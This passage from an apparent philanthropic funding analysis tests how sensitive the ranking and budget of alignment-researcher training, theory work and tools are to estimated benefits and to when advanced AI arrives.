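A 1% change in either benefit is enough, as is moving one percentage point from early to late arrival. The benefit of training is the most important of these numbers because it is among the hardest to estimate. Official statistics show how long a doctorate takes, but nobody has measured how much one more alignment researcher reduces the risk from advanced AI. If the benefit were 1 instead of 2, training would fall to last place at 50/30/20. If it were 3, training would be far ahead, with a value of 1.20.

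By comparison, at 50/30/20, theory would need a benefit of about 4.7 instead of 3 to come first, and tools would need about 1.27 instead of 1. At 20/30/50, theory would overtake training with a benefit of just over 3.3, so anyone who expects a long wait should also examine the estimate of theory's benefit closely.

The budget is less sensitive than the ranking to the estimated benefit of training. As that estimate rises from 1 to 3, training's share of the starting budget rises from $3.4 million to $7.6 million a year. The foundation can begin with $6 million for training and try to improve the estimate. After three years, it could ask the people who run research teams which of its trainees they hired, what they worked on, and whether the team would have found someone equally good without the programme.
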